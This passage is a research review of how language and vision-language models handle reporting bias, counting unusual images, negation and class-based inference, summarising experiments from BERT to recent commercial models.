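In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that models partly do. They estimated from US statistics how often people do various things in a lifetime, and compared the estimates with web counts and with the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". The models came closer than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but did worse for breathing and thinking. They exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did, and BERT's most probable completion of "The person is ___" was "killed". Overall, the counts were closest to the estimated frequencies, with a distance of 2.94 (zero would be a perfect match), compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

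However, the sentence isn't a question about how often people do something. "The person is breathing" is an odd thing to write, so a model that predicts text well should give it a low probability. The experiment therefore shows that these models predict what people write, which is what pre-training rewards, but leaves open whether a better question would elicit what is normal.

Shwartz and Choi also tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea about sentences with "but". In a test that asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, they had the models score statements such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" alongside ordinary ones. Accuracy fell for four of the five models and rose by one point for the other. Because onions are associated with watering eyes, one model wrongly rated it plausible that a cook's eyes surprisingly stayed dry after the onions ran out.

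In their last experiment, they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 1.17 million Wikipedia sentences with the colour words hidden. On another 10,000 sentences, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 70.1%. But the correct answer was whatever colour the writer had used, even in a sentence about a blue cat. Before fine-tuning, green was not among the top three colours for a tasty banana in either BERT-large or RoBERTa-large, but afterwards it ranked first in both. Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences thus made the models better at reproducing the bias.

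### Larger models and models that have seen pictures

Researchers have since tested two remedies on Paik and colleagues' colour data. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested the first, scale, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* They gave much larger text-only models the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color ___", replacing "bananas" with the name of each object in turn, after five worked examples about other objects. The table shows how often the models' first choice was right for objects with a single typical colour. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates because OpenAI didn't publish them.

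| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Book counts | none | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 ada | 0.35 | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 | 82.3% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew, its rank correlation with people over all 521 objects rose from 52.6 to 66.2, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 62.0 to 60.1. Only the largest versions agreed with people more than with the counts. The 80.8% figure may understate PaLM's performance, because Liu and colleagues examined ten errors and found only one clear mistake, about red picnic baskets. The other nine involved ambiguous questions or problems in the data.

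Size could help in two ways, and the study can't separate them. Larger models may remember longer passages that state an object's colour, which counts of two- and three-word phrases miss. They may also have learned how writers use "most". RoBERTa still ranked green first after "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", as if the extra words made no difference. A model that has learned what usually follows "most" can ignore the many green bananas in recipes and shopping advice. If so, the text already contained the evidence, and small models failed to use it.

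Paik and colleagues had tried the other remedy, using a model trained on pictures. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learns to match photographs with their captions. Since CLIP can't fill in blanks, they froze each model and trained a small network to predict an object's colour distribution from the model's internal representation of the object's name. With 311 training objects, the rank agreement with people on new objects was 63.9 for CLIP, 54.9 for RoBERTa and 54.0 for GPT-2. With only 13, CLIP's lead over RoBERTa was under three points.

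Pictures therefore helped a model of modest size, but models with more than about 100 billion parameters learned the colours of most single-colour objects from text alone. Paik and colleagues had concluded that reporting bias naturally limits what models can learn from text. Liu and colleagues' results show that, for typical colours, this limit is much higher than it seemed in 2021.

### How many legs a bird has

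Numbers test the same weakness more clearly, because facts such as a bird having two legs are not open to debate. In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) collected 1,131 statements from a volunteer-written collection of everyday knowledge, on topics from bicycles to the faces of a cube. They hid the number in each statement, as in "A bird usually has ___ legs", and had the model rank twelve number words, from "no" and "zero" to "ten". BERT-large ranked "four" first for the bird.

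Lin and colleagues then inserted an adjective before the noun in many of the sentences. When they changed "wheels" to "round wheels" in one sentence, BERT's answer went from "four", which was correct, to "two". The second column below covers all 3,145 sentences, original and reworded.

| | Original sentences | With reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| BERT-large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
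| RoBERTa-large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| People, no reference material | 89.7% | 88.3% |

BERT-large scored about 21% on the reworded sentences alone. An adjective that leaves the number unchanged affects a model that relies on the words next to the blank rather than on the connection between wheels and their vehicle.

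BERT-large tended to predict "four" whatever the subject was. When Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the first blank of "a ___ usually has ___ legs", "four" received 39% of the probability on average and "two" 18%. A correct answer about a dog therefore tells us very little about whether the model knows how many legs dogs have. Fine-tuning on about 10,500 other sentences containing numbers raised scores on the original sentences by 8 to 12 points and made the models less sensitive to rewording, but they still scored far below people.

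### Three-legged chickens

That gap has since closed for familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of well-known animals, logos, flags and game boards to five commercial models that accept images as well as text, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3. The models correctly answered every question about what these things were and what features they usually have, such as the number of a puma's legs.

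The researchers then used image-generation programs to alter the pictures, giving 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth, and asked the models how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.1% of the time, and two of the five got none right. They answered correctly for about 6% of the altered logos, such as an Adidas shoe with four stripes, and about 9% of the flags with an added or missing star or stripe. Across seven kinds of picture, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the usual one, such as four legs for a mammal. Vo and colleagues saw similar results with GPT-5 and Grok-4.

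These errors lean towards what is normal, whereas BERT's errors about bananas and murders leaned towards what people find worth writing about. Real photographs almost never show a three-legged chicken, so a model that recognises a chicken and has learned how many legs chickens usually have will almost always be right to answer "two".

Some of the errors may still be failures to see or count. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' pictures, so some of the pictures are hard, and a bird's thin legs or a small badge on a car are easy to miss. Vo and colleagues answer that a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the image-processing part of vision-language models with 95% accuracy. That test needs access to a model's internals, so it is weak evidence about the commercial models.

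Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) removed most of this doubt in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one edit, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and checked by hand that the parts were clearly visible. Twenty-five people looked at each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, mostly open ones, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but its 47.5% on the altered ones was lower than the 64.6% scored by the open model Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

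The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers about altered pictures and another wrong number in 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had erred at random on these four-option questions. The pattern was nearly the same when the models had to write the number themselves. They were much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%).

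Several remedies helped a little. Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count what they saw raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Letting four open models reason at length added 3.8 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, which suggests that models recall the usual number because they recognise the creature in the picture. Removing the background had a larger effect in Vo and colleagues' tests, raising accuracy from 17% to 38%.

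Making models larger does not clearly fix the problem either. Larger versions did better on altered pictures in most of the open model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but did worse in the two families that Vo and colleagues compared.

### Captions that leave out the count

Training on pictures may not supply the quantities that writers omit, because models learn from pictures together with captions, and Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captions have a reporting bias of their own. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. In LAION, a collection of two billion web images with captions, 8.8% of captions contain a number word or similar term, but Kamath and colleagues estimated from hand-checked samples that only 1.7% count something visible in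 the picture. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%, and black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. This may explain why pictures helped CLIP with colour.

More pictures improved counting, but slowly. Kamath and colleagues tested open versions of CLIP on ordinary photographs of two to ten objects, where guessing would score 11%. The smallest version scored 43%, a larger one 64%, and the two largest about 60%. From the trend across 32 models, they estimated that CLIP would need several orders of magnitude more computation to match people.

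Newer commercial models have come much closer on such photographs. GPT-4o scored 91% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 92%, but the later Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to count any of the extra legs in Vo and colleagues' pictures correctly. Counting when the answer is unexpected is evidently a separate ability from ordinary counting, and neither more text nor more pictures has yet produced it.

Deliberately collecting training data that includes counts has helped somewhat. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs, 23% of the captions included a count if the instructions didn't ask for one, and 38% to 43% did if the instructions asked. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on the ordinary photographs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of its usual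 training data. Vo and colleagues found a larger difference on altered pictures. Models trained specifically to count, including Molmo with 72 billion parameters, averaged 36%, about twice the score of the five commercial models.

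## Questions with "not" in them

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words the same. A table of pair counts gives the same answer for "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", because it records only how often "birds" and "fly" appear together. Zhang and colleagues' models learned invented facts from a few plain statements, and gave "Copperton" much the same probability with and without "not". Other researchers have tested whether the same happens with facts from pre-training.

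### Birds can fly, birds cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added a negation to sentences from the LAMA probe to make 42,867 pairs such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" and "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negative sentence.

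They measured the similarity of the two answers in two ways. The simpler measure is how often the model's first choice is the same word for both sentences. The other is a rank correlation between the model's whole rankings of candidate words, which is 100 when the two orders are identical. The table shows both measures for BERT-large and the first for the version of ELMo trained on more text. ELMo is an older model that isn't a transformer.

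| Facts | Rank correlation, BERT-large | Same first word, BERT-large | Same first word, ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 88.3 | 20.1% | 22.9% |
| One-to-one, such as capitals | 47.2 | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| Many-to-one, such as native language | 84.8 | 45.0% | 89.4% |
| Many-to-many, such as diplomatic relations | 88.9 | 54.2% | 80.5% |
| ConceptNet | 88.6 | 31.3% | 53.5% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly ignore negation and choose words that co-occur with the subject. The high correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, since thousands of words fit neither the positive nor the negated sentence and rank low in both. As a check, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of positive sentences about different subjects, such as Einstein's birthplace and Newton's. For most kinds of fact, changing the subject altered BERT's word rankings more than adding "not" did.

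The first-word figures are easier to interpret, and they show that BERT-large often did change its answer. Some of the changes were sensible. It completed "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari", and its top words after "The capital of X is not" were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are more likely in real text than the name of a wrong city. But it gave "Plato" a much higher probability after "Platonism is not named after" than after "Platonism is named after". Some of the repeated words were not errors, because BERT-large got only about a third of the Wikidata facts right. If it wrongly gives London as someone's birthplace, repeating "London" after "was not born in" makes a true sentence.

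"Birds cannot fly" is also plausible text, because people who write "birds cannot" are often writing about penguins or ostriches, and pre-training rewards likely text whether or not it is true.

### A misleading first word

Kassner and Schütze's other test puts a single word and a question mark in front of the sentence. After "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large answered "talk". They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so each percentage below is the share of correct answers it lost.

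| Facts | Number | Random word | Answer to a similar question | BERT's own second-best word | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as capitals | 661 | 12.7% | 20.6% | 30.1% | 28.1% |
| Many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1% | 48.3% | 59.9% | 41.2% |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1% | 59.6% | 82.9% | 70.6% |
| Birthplaces | 386 | 11.7% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 98.4% |

For "Munich is located in ___", the random word was "Dinosaurs?", the answer to a similar question was "Somalia?", and the word BERT had ranked high, though clearly below the correct one, was "Prussia?". In the last column, 20 short remarks such as "Good to know." separate "Prussia?" from the sentence about Munich.

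BERT-large lost the fewest correct answers about capitals, which are among the best-documented facts, and nearly all of its correct answers about birthplaces, many of which it may have guessed from people's names. This fits the idea that a fact is harder to dislodge when the training text states it often, although Kassner and Schütze didn't count how often each fact appeared there. The test is also somewhat unfair, because somebody who writes "Kiev?" just before a sentence about a birthplace usually has a reason, so BERT was applying a habit that works in ordinary text. Still, a person who knows where Munich is would not say it is in Prussia just because "Prussia?" came before the sentence.

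### A corpus that is half negative

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles negation badly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in its training text. They tested BERT on an artificial text in which the two were equally common. It described 200 subjects using 20 adjectives, in ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". The subjects were divided into ten groups whose members all had the same properties. If a subject x was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true.

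They trained a small BERT from scratch on this text. For 70% of the subjects, it saw every true sentence, positive and negative. For the others, it saw only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and they tested it on the missing sentences. A model could infer those from the opposite adjective, since whatever is good is not bad, or from the other members of the group.

BERT's accuracy was 0.9 on the sentences it had seen but only 0.2 on unseen ones. The paper's appendix instead describes test accuracy as levelling off at about 0.5, as guessing would, since half the adjectives are true of any subject. Either figure means BERT had memorised the sentences without learning the pattern behind them. When Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it scored 1.0 on unseen sentences too.

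BERT did badly even on a text that was half negative, so rarity does not seem to be the whole explanation. It did equally badly on missing positive sentences, so its difficulty was with inferring one sentence from another, not with the word "not" in particular. Fine-tuning gave it false sentences labelled as false, which this text lacked and ordinary text seldom has. However, the artificial language had only 349 tokens, and BERT read the text 2,000 times, which encourages memorising. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training on billions of varied sentences.

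Negation is common in real text. According to figures that Tan and Blanco (2026) cite in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, over 28% of sentences in books and about 9% of those in Wikipedia contain a negation, and BERT learned from books and Wikipedia. But any particular negated fact is rare. Hardly anybody writes that Paris is not the capital of Spain, since nobody thinks it is, and one could write the same of thousands of other cities. The closest sentences in the training text are about Spain's capital and contain "Madrid".

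### Synonyms, antonyms and butter made of wood

Models also confuse opposite relations when the sentence has no "not" in it. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* compared models' answers for a ConceptNet relation and for its opposite, such as a word's synonym and its antonym, using only subjects with known answers to both. BERT-large's first word was the same for both in 37% of cases, GPT-2's in 56% and GPT-3's in 47%. BERT-large's first word was a known answer to the opposite relation 13% of the time in one direction and 5% in the other.

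This mistake is to be expected from learning by shared surroundings, as Harris described it. "Cheap" and "expensive" fit into most of the same sentences, so the words around them do little to show which words are opposites. Fine-tuning BERT on ConceptNet triples reduced the outright errors but slightly increased the overlap between synonyms and antonyms. The results for the other three pairs of relations (what something has as a property, desires or is capable of, and the negative of each) are less reliable because, judging by the percentages, they seem to cover only 43, 19 and 5 subjects.

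Some of the overlap may come from models giving the same answers whatever the subject. In a sample of 100 questions about what things are made of, "wood", "metal" and "glass" were among the smaller BERT's top ten words for more than 70% of the subjects. Its first answer for butter was "wood". Larger models did much the same. BERT similarly gives most creatures four legs, and answers of this kind also matter for negation in current models.

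### Eight recent models

Tests after BERT used larger models and more natural wording. For instance, *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) showed the model the sentence without "not" before asking it to complete the negated one. According to a later review of this research, models of the GPT-3 period were often insensitive to negation, and larger ones did no better, or even did worse, unless their developers had tuned them to follow instructions.

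Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions and tested eight newer models tuned to follow instructions on up to 52,743 of them. They took facts, logic problems and questions about pictures from six existing tests, including PopQA, and negated each with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, so giving the same answer to the negated question is always wrong. This avoids the ambiguity in Kassner and Schütze's figures.

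The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. The table shows five of the eight models. The last two columns cover PopQA, with questions such as "What is not the capital of India?", and RippleEdits, with sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___".

| Model | Repeated, average of all tests | PopQA questions | RippleEdits sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
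| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 37.4% | 31.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 60.9% | 59.2% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.5% |

When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases. Larger Gemma models repeated their original answer less often than smaller ones.

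The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, though the strength of this pattern varied between them. A person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to name something else. We would expect the opposite from a model if a strong link between "Spain" and "Madrid" competes with the effect of "not". Yoon and colleagues didn't count how often the names appear together in training text, so they didn't test whether the confident answers are also the frequent pairings.

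### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues studied how "not" takes effect by copying parts of a model's internal state between a question and its negated version, in both directions, and recording how the answer changed. They mostly used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", information about "not" moves in the early layers to "the capital of", the words that give the type of answer. In the middle layers it moves to the end of the question, where the model forms its answer.

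There, negation shifts the model's representation in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. The average cosine similarity to the mean shift was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical directions. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of the cases where it had successfully changed it. The shift therefore works as a general signal and doesn't contain a particular replacement answer.

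In later layers, the signal has three effects. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other words, normally look back at "Spain" and retrieve "Madrid". The signal makes them do this less. Other heads look more at "the capital of", which makes cities in general more likely. A small group of neurons then makes particular cities, such as Paris, more likely.

These neurons promote mostly the same candidates whichever answer the model has to avoid. A replacement chosen this way is usually right, since almost any other city will do, but it fails when the usual replacement is the original answer. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed its answer in 34% of these cases and 53% of the others. Older research suggests that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude, though later work indicates that the steps can overlap.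 Gemma doesn't seem to use the original answer in this way.

The mechanism also operates when the model fails, but more weakly. In one important attention head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its original answer. Doubling the changes in 256 selected neurons made Gemma stop giving that answer in 41% of its failures.

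*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of positive and negative sentences. For a sentence such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", the model had to prefer one of two words. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding "not" moved the odds towards the right word in at least 95% of pairs, so the models did respond to the negation, but often not strongly enough to change their answer.

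Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they stopped these layers from reading earlier words, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negative sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same questions they tested it on. Across checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, accuracy on negative sentences fell sharply early in pre-training and then partly recovered. This fits Zhang and colleagues' point that models tend to learn co-occurrence first.

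Yoon and colleagues instead locate the weakness in the correction itself, which can be too small or favour the wrong candidate. The two accounts are compatible, since a correction is too small only relative to the support for the original answer. Neither yet explains why confident answers are harder to change. Yoon and colleagues found no sign in any of four models that the heads that retrieve the original answer support it more strongly in the failed cases. The shared signal was also much weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting it at layer 24 raised the rate at which the original answer came back from 5% to 42% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5. In Llama 3.1, subtracting it had an effect only at earlier layers.

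### Making the correction larger

Since the correction is often in the right direction but too small, Yoon and colleagues trained a model to make it larger, especially where the original answer was confident. Their method works with the scores from which a model computes its word probabilities. If z(x) is the list of scores for the original question and z(x′) the list for the negated one, the training target is:

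target = z(x) + β [z(x′) − z(x)], with β ≥ 1

With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. Larger values of β extend the change that "not" produced. The method uses the smallest β at which some other word beats the original answer by as much as the original answer beat its nearest rival in the question without "not".

In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 for the original question, and 8 and 7 for the negated one. "Madrid" led by 4 originally, so "Paris" must now lead by 4. The scores become 10 − 2β and 6 + β, so "Paris" leads by 3β − 4, which reaches 4 when β is about 2.7. A more confident original answer requires a bigger lead and usually a larger β. A second part of the training penalises any change to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

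After training on about 15,000 pairs from PopQA, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed its answer in 97% of PopQA cases, up from 58%, and in 85% of cases on the other five tests, up from 47%. Its average on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning, with another question's answer as the target, raised the PopQA figure just as much, but the model then gave almost the same few answers to everything.

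The new method didn't teach Gemma to exclude a known answer reliably. When the original answer was also its most frequent replacement, Gemma changed the answer only 40% of the time after training, up from 34% before. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the rate to 19%.

### Would anyone ask what is not the capital of Spain?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is grammatical, but it has thousands of correct answers and hardly anyone would ask it. A chat assistant might reasonably assume the user had mistyped and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna screen 126,756 candidate pairs and kept those it judged to be grammatical, unambiguous and a denial of the whole original question, but they told it not to reject a question for being unusual. GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. Its grades for one model agreed with people's in 96% of checked decisions. The study has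 no human scores for the questions themselves.

All eight models repeated their answer more often on incomplete sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", than on PopQA's questions. Nobody would read that sentence as a mistyped request for his occupation, so the idea that models charitably correct the question doesn't explain these results.

For some negated questions, though, the literal reading is the unnatural one. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". They worded the same negated question in two ways, with "incorrect" or "invalid" ("Is it incorrect that…?") and with "not correct" or "not valid" ("Is it not correct that…?"). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the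 time with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% with "not". Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

Sonnet 4.6's score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions means it systematically gave the opposite of the expected answer. In conversation, "Is it not correct that he might come?" invites the listener to agree, and Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 84.5% of the time. Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity. The low score may therefore reflect a good grasp of English usage rather than a failure with negation. The models still had some difficulty with the unambiguous wording. Averaged over all the models, which mostly answered without reasoning first, accuracy was 70% for "Is it correct that…?" and 56% for "Is it incorrect that…?".

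In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) added "not" to answers, dialogue replies and summaries, so that true statements became false and false ones true. Four small open models had to judge whether each statement was accurate. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters correctly judged 77% of the original answers to questions and 55% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. For dialogue replies, its accuracy fell from 78% to 45%. The models also tended to label negated statements as false. Because the test uses ordinary statements, these results are stronger evidence of a real weakness than answers to odd questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", but they cover only models with at most eight billion parameters.

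More training on negation in ordinary text helps a little. Tan and Blanco further pre-trained models on about 1.7 million examples from Wikipedia, in which the models had to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Training on negations such as "unable" and "careless" helped most, while "not" and other single words generally helped least. After training on words like "unable", BERT-large's accuracy on CondaQA, a reading test built around negation, rose from 46.8% to 50.1%. The share of related question groups it answered entirely correctly rose from 2.2% to 6.7%.

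## Whether learning that birds fly teaches that robins fly

Kassner and Schütze's small BERT memorised its artificial text but did not infer the sentences that the text implied. In ordinary English, a common inference of this sort is that the members of a class have the properties of the class. For example, if robins are birds and birds can fly, then robins can fly.

The inference matters because people rarely write down everyday knowledge for each particular case. Suppose there are names for 1,000 kinds of bird, and birds share 50 properties. A learner that makes the inference needs 1,050 statements, 1,000 to classify the kinds as birds and 50 to describe birds in general, while a learner that can't make it needs 50,000. People may never have written some of those, such as that a particular warbler has lungs, and more text helps the second learner only if it contains the missing pairings.

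BERT gives "fly" a relatively high probability after "Robins can". It may have inferred this from text about birds, or learned it from text where "robins" and "fly" appear together. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) tried to find out which by adding sentences to BERT's training text in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*.

### Adding "birds can fly" to BERT's training text

Porada and colleagues trained their own copy of BERT-base, the smaller of the original BERT models, on Wikipedia and a collection of books for a million steps. Each step updated the model's parameters once, using a batch of 256 passages. They saved 20 checkpoints, one every 50,000 steps.

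Their 711 test items each have three statements: one about a class ("A boat has a hull"), one that places a member in the class ("A canoe is a boat"), and the conclusion ("A canoe has a hull"). At each checkpoint, they replaced 20 sentences in a batch with statements of one kind, let BERT take a single training step, and measured how the step changed the probability of the other statements:

gain = log p(word after the step) − log p(word before the step)

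They did this 200 times per checkpoint, so each item appeared in about five batches. A training step on sentences like "Birds can fly" might make many verbs more likely after "Robins can", so they also measured the gain of a control word. The control for "birds" was another class at the same level, such as "fish", and the control for "fly" was something fish do, such as "swim". The table uses the robin as an example, but its numbers are averages over all items.

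| Sentence added | Sentence tested | Late in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can fly | Birds can ___ | "fly" gained more than "swim" |
| Robins are birds | Robins are ___ | "birds" gained more than "fish" |
| Birds can fly | Robins can ___ | "fly" and "swim" gained the same |
| Birds can fly | Robins are ___ | "fish" gained more than "birds" |
| Robins are birds | Robins can ___ | "swim" gained more than "fly" |

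BERT learned the conclusions over the million steps, since the gap between the correct words and the controls widened. But the third and fifth rows suggest it didn't learn them from the premises. "Fish" gained more than "birds" throughout the second half of pre-training. If BERT had been learning to make the inference, the correct words should have pulled further ahead as training went on. Porada and colleagues concluded that BERT picks up this kind of knowledge from words that appear together.

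### What one training step can show

The gain is a difference of logarithms, so a word whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 gains as much as one that rises from 10% to 20%. The control words started from lower probabilities, which may have made gains easier. Porada and colleagues therefore also compared how high each word ranked, and found no clear difference between correct words and controls. However, a single step changed their measure of rank by only a few ten-thousandths, so this check was unlikely to find a difference.

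BERT also assigned low probability to many of the conclusions. The average log-probability of the correct word was about −9 at best, or 1 in 8,000, compared with −10.3 for a random guess from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000. An average of logarithms gives a lot of weight to the worst items, so BERT may have assigned high probability to some of the conclusions. But the experiment shows little about how it learned those.

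The third row is the most direct test of the inference, and there "fly" gained no more than "swim". But BERT's training text probably contained many statements that birds fly, so one more sentence may have added little. The result about "fish" is striking but doesn't test the inference, because "birds can fly" doesn't imply that robins are birds.

The experiment is fair evidence that a BERT of this size doesn't extend a single sentence about a class to the class's members, and that longer pre-training doesn't change this. It is weaker evidence that BERT never makes the inference. In a 2021 draft, Porada and colleagues wrote that BERT does not acquire common-sense knowledge from premises and learned inferences. In the published version, they claim only that its ability to do so doesn't improve during pre-training, and they list the single step and the single type of inference as limitations.

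### The same model after fine-tuning

The test items came from *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020), in which Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues reported a more hopeful result. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on about 31,000 examples to judge whether statements such as "A whale has a belly button" are true. In some tests the model first read the general rule, "A mammal has a belly button", mixed with irrelevant or misleading statements. In others it also read that a whale is a mammal. The table compares RoBERTa-large with an older type of network whose only pre-trained part was its GloVe word vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

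| What the model read first | RoBERTa-large | Network with word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| The rule about mammals | 88.8% | 76.1% |
| The rule, and that whales are mammals | 99.7% | 79.8% |

In the second row, the model has to supply the fact that whales are mammals. Talmor and colleagues checked whether it did by asking it separately about class statements like this one. Its final answer was right 99.7% of the time when it judged all the relevant class statements correctly, and 13.0% of the time when it got them all wrong. Adding the correct class statements where the model had been wrong raised the overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%. The pattern was similar with invented properties, which the model could not have learned about beforehand.

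Porada and colleagues fine-tuned their own BERT the same way, and it scored 89% with only the rule. When they fine-tuned the earlier checkpoints, the score was 51% with no pre-training, 81% after 50,000 steps and 89% after 950,000. Pre-training evidently gave the model knowledge of classes that fine-tuning could teach it to use.

The two results are compatible, because the fine-tuned model is given the rule about mammals just before it answers, whereas in Porada and colleagues' main experiment the rule could affect the answer only by changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning also gave the model thousands of examples of the inference. Some of the 89% may come from similarity rather than inference, since a model that only represents "whale" as closer to "mammal" than to "fish" will usually pick the right rule. This is probably roughly how the network with word vectors gained about 15 points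 from the rule.

### From robins to sparrows

Similarity could also explain how a model learns that robins fly without reading it. Harris's idea of shared surroundings implies that if a model has seen "robin" and "sparrow" in many of the same contexts, it may treat what it reads about sparrows as partly true of robins. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested this with eight invented things, arranged in a tree so that those on nearby branches shared more properties. They mixed sentences that described these things but never named the categories into the continued pre-training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

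One property appeared with only one of the eight, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". The models gave "chubbles bragely" a higher probability for the "ruper", the bisder's nearest relative, than they gave to properties of more distant things. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, this advantage disappeared. So next-word prediction is enough for a model to extend a property to similar things that the text never paired with it.

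The effect was stronger in models with more pre-training, which differs from Porada and colleagues' result, but weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact separately and so have less need for categories, and the larger Pythia models did memorise faster. The models also lost the pattern once they stopped seeing the invented sentences.

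These sentences made up 2% to 4% of the tokens for 5,000 steps, a far larger share than most facts get in ordinary text. The experiment also shows knowledge spreading between similar things, not from a general statement to the members of a class. A model that generalizes by similarity would do well on robins, which resemble most birds, and badly on a little-known bird that resembles something else.

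### Facts from separate documents

To answer "Can robins fly?" by inference, a model has to find that robins are birds and then that birds can fly. Most recent experiments on such two-step questions use facts about people, because questions about them have definite answers that are hard to guess. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four chat models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also trained the models on two-step questions and answers about other invented couples, so that the models could learn to combine such facts.

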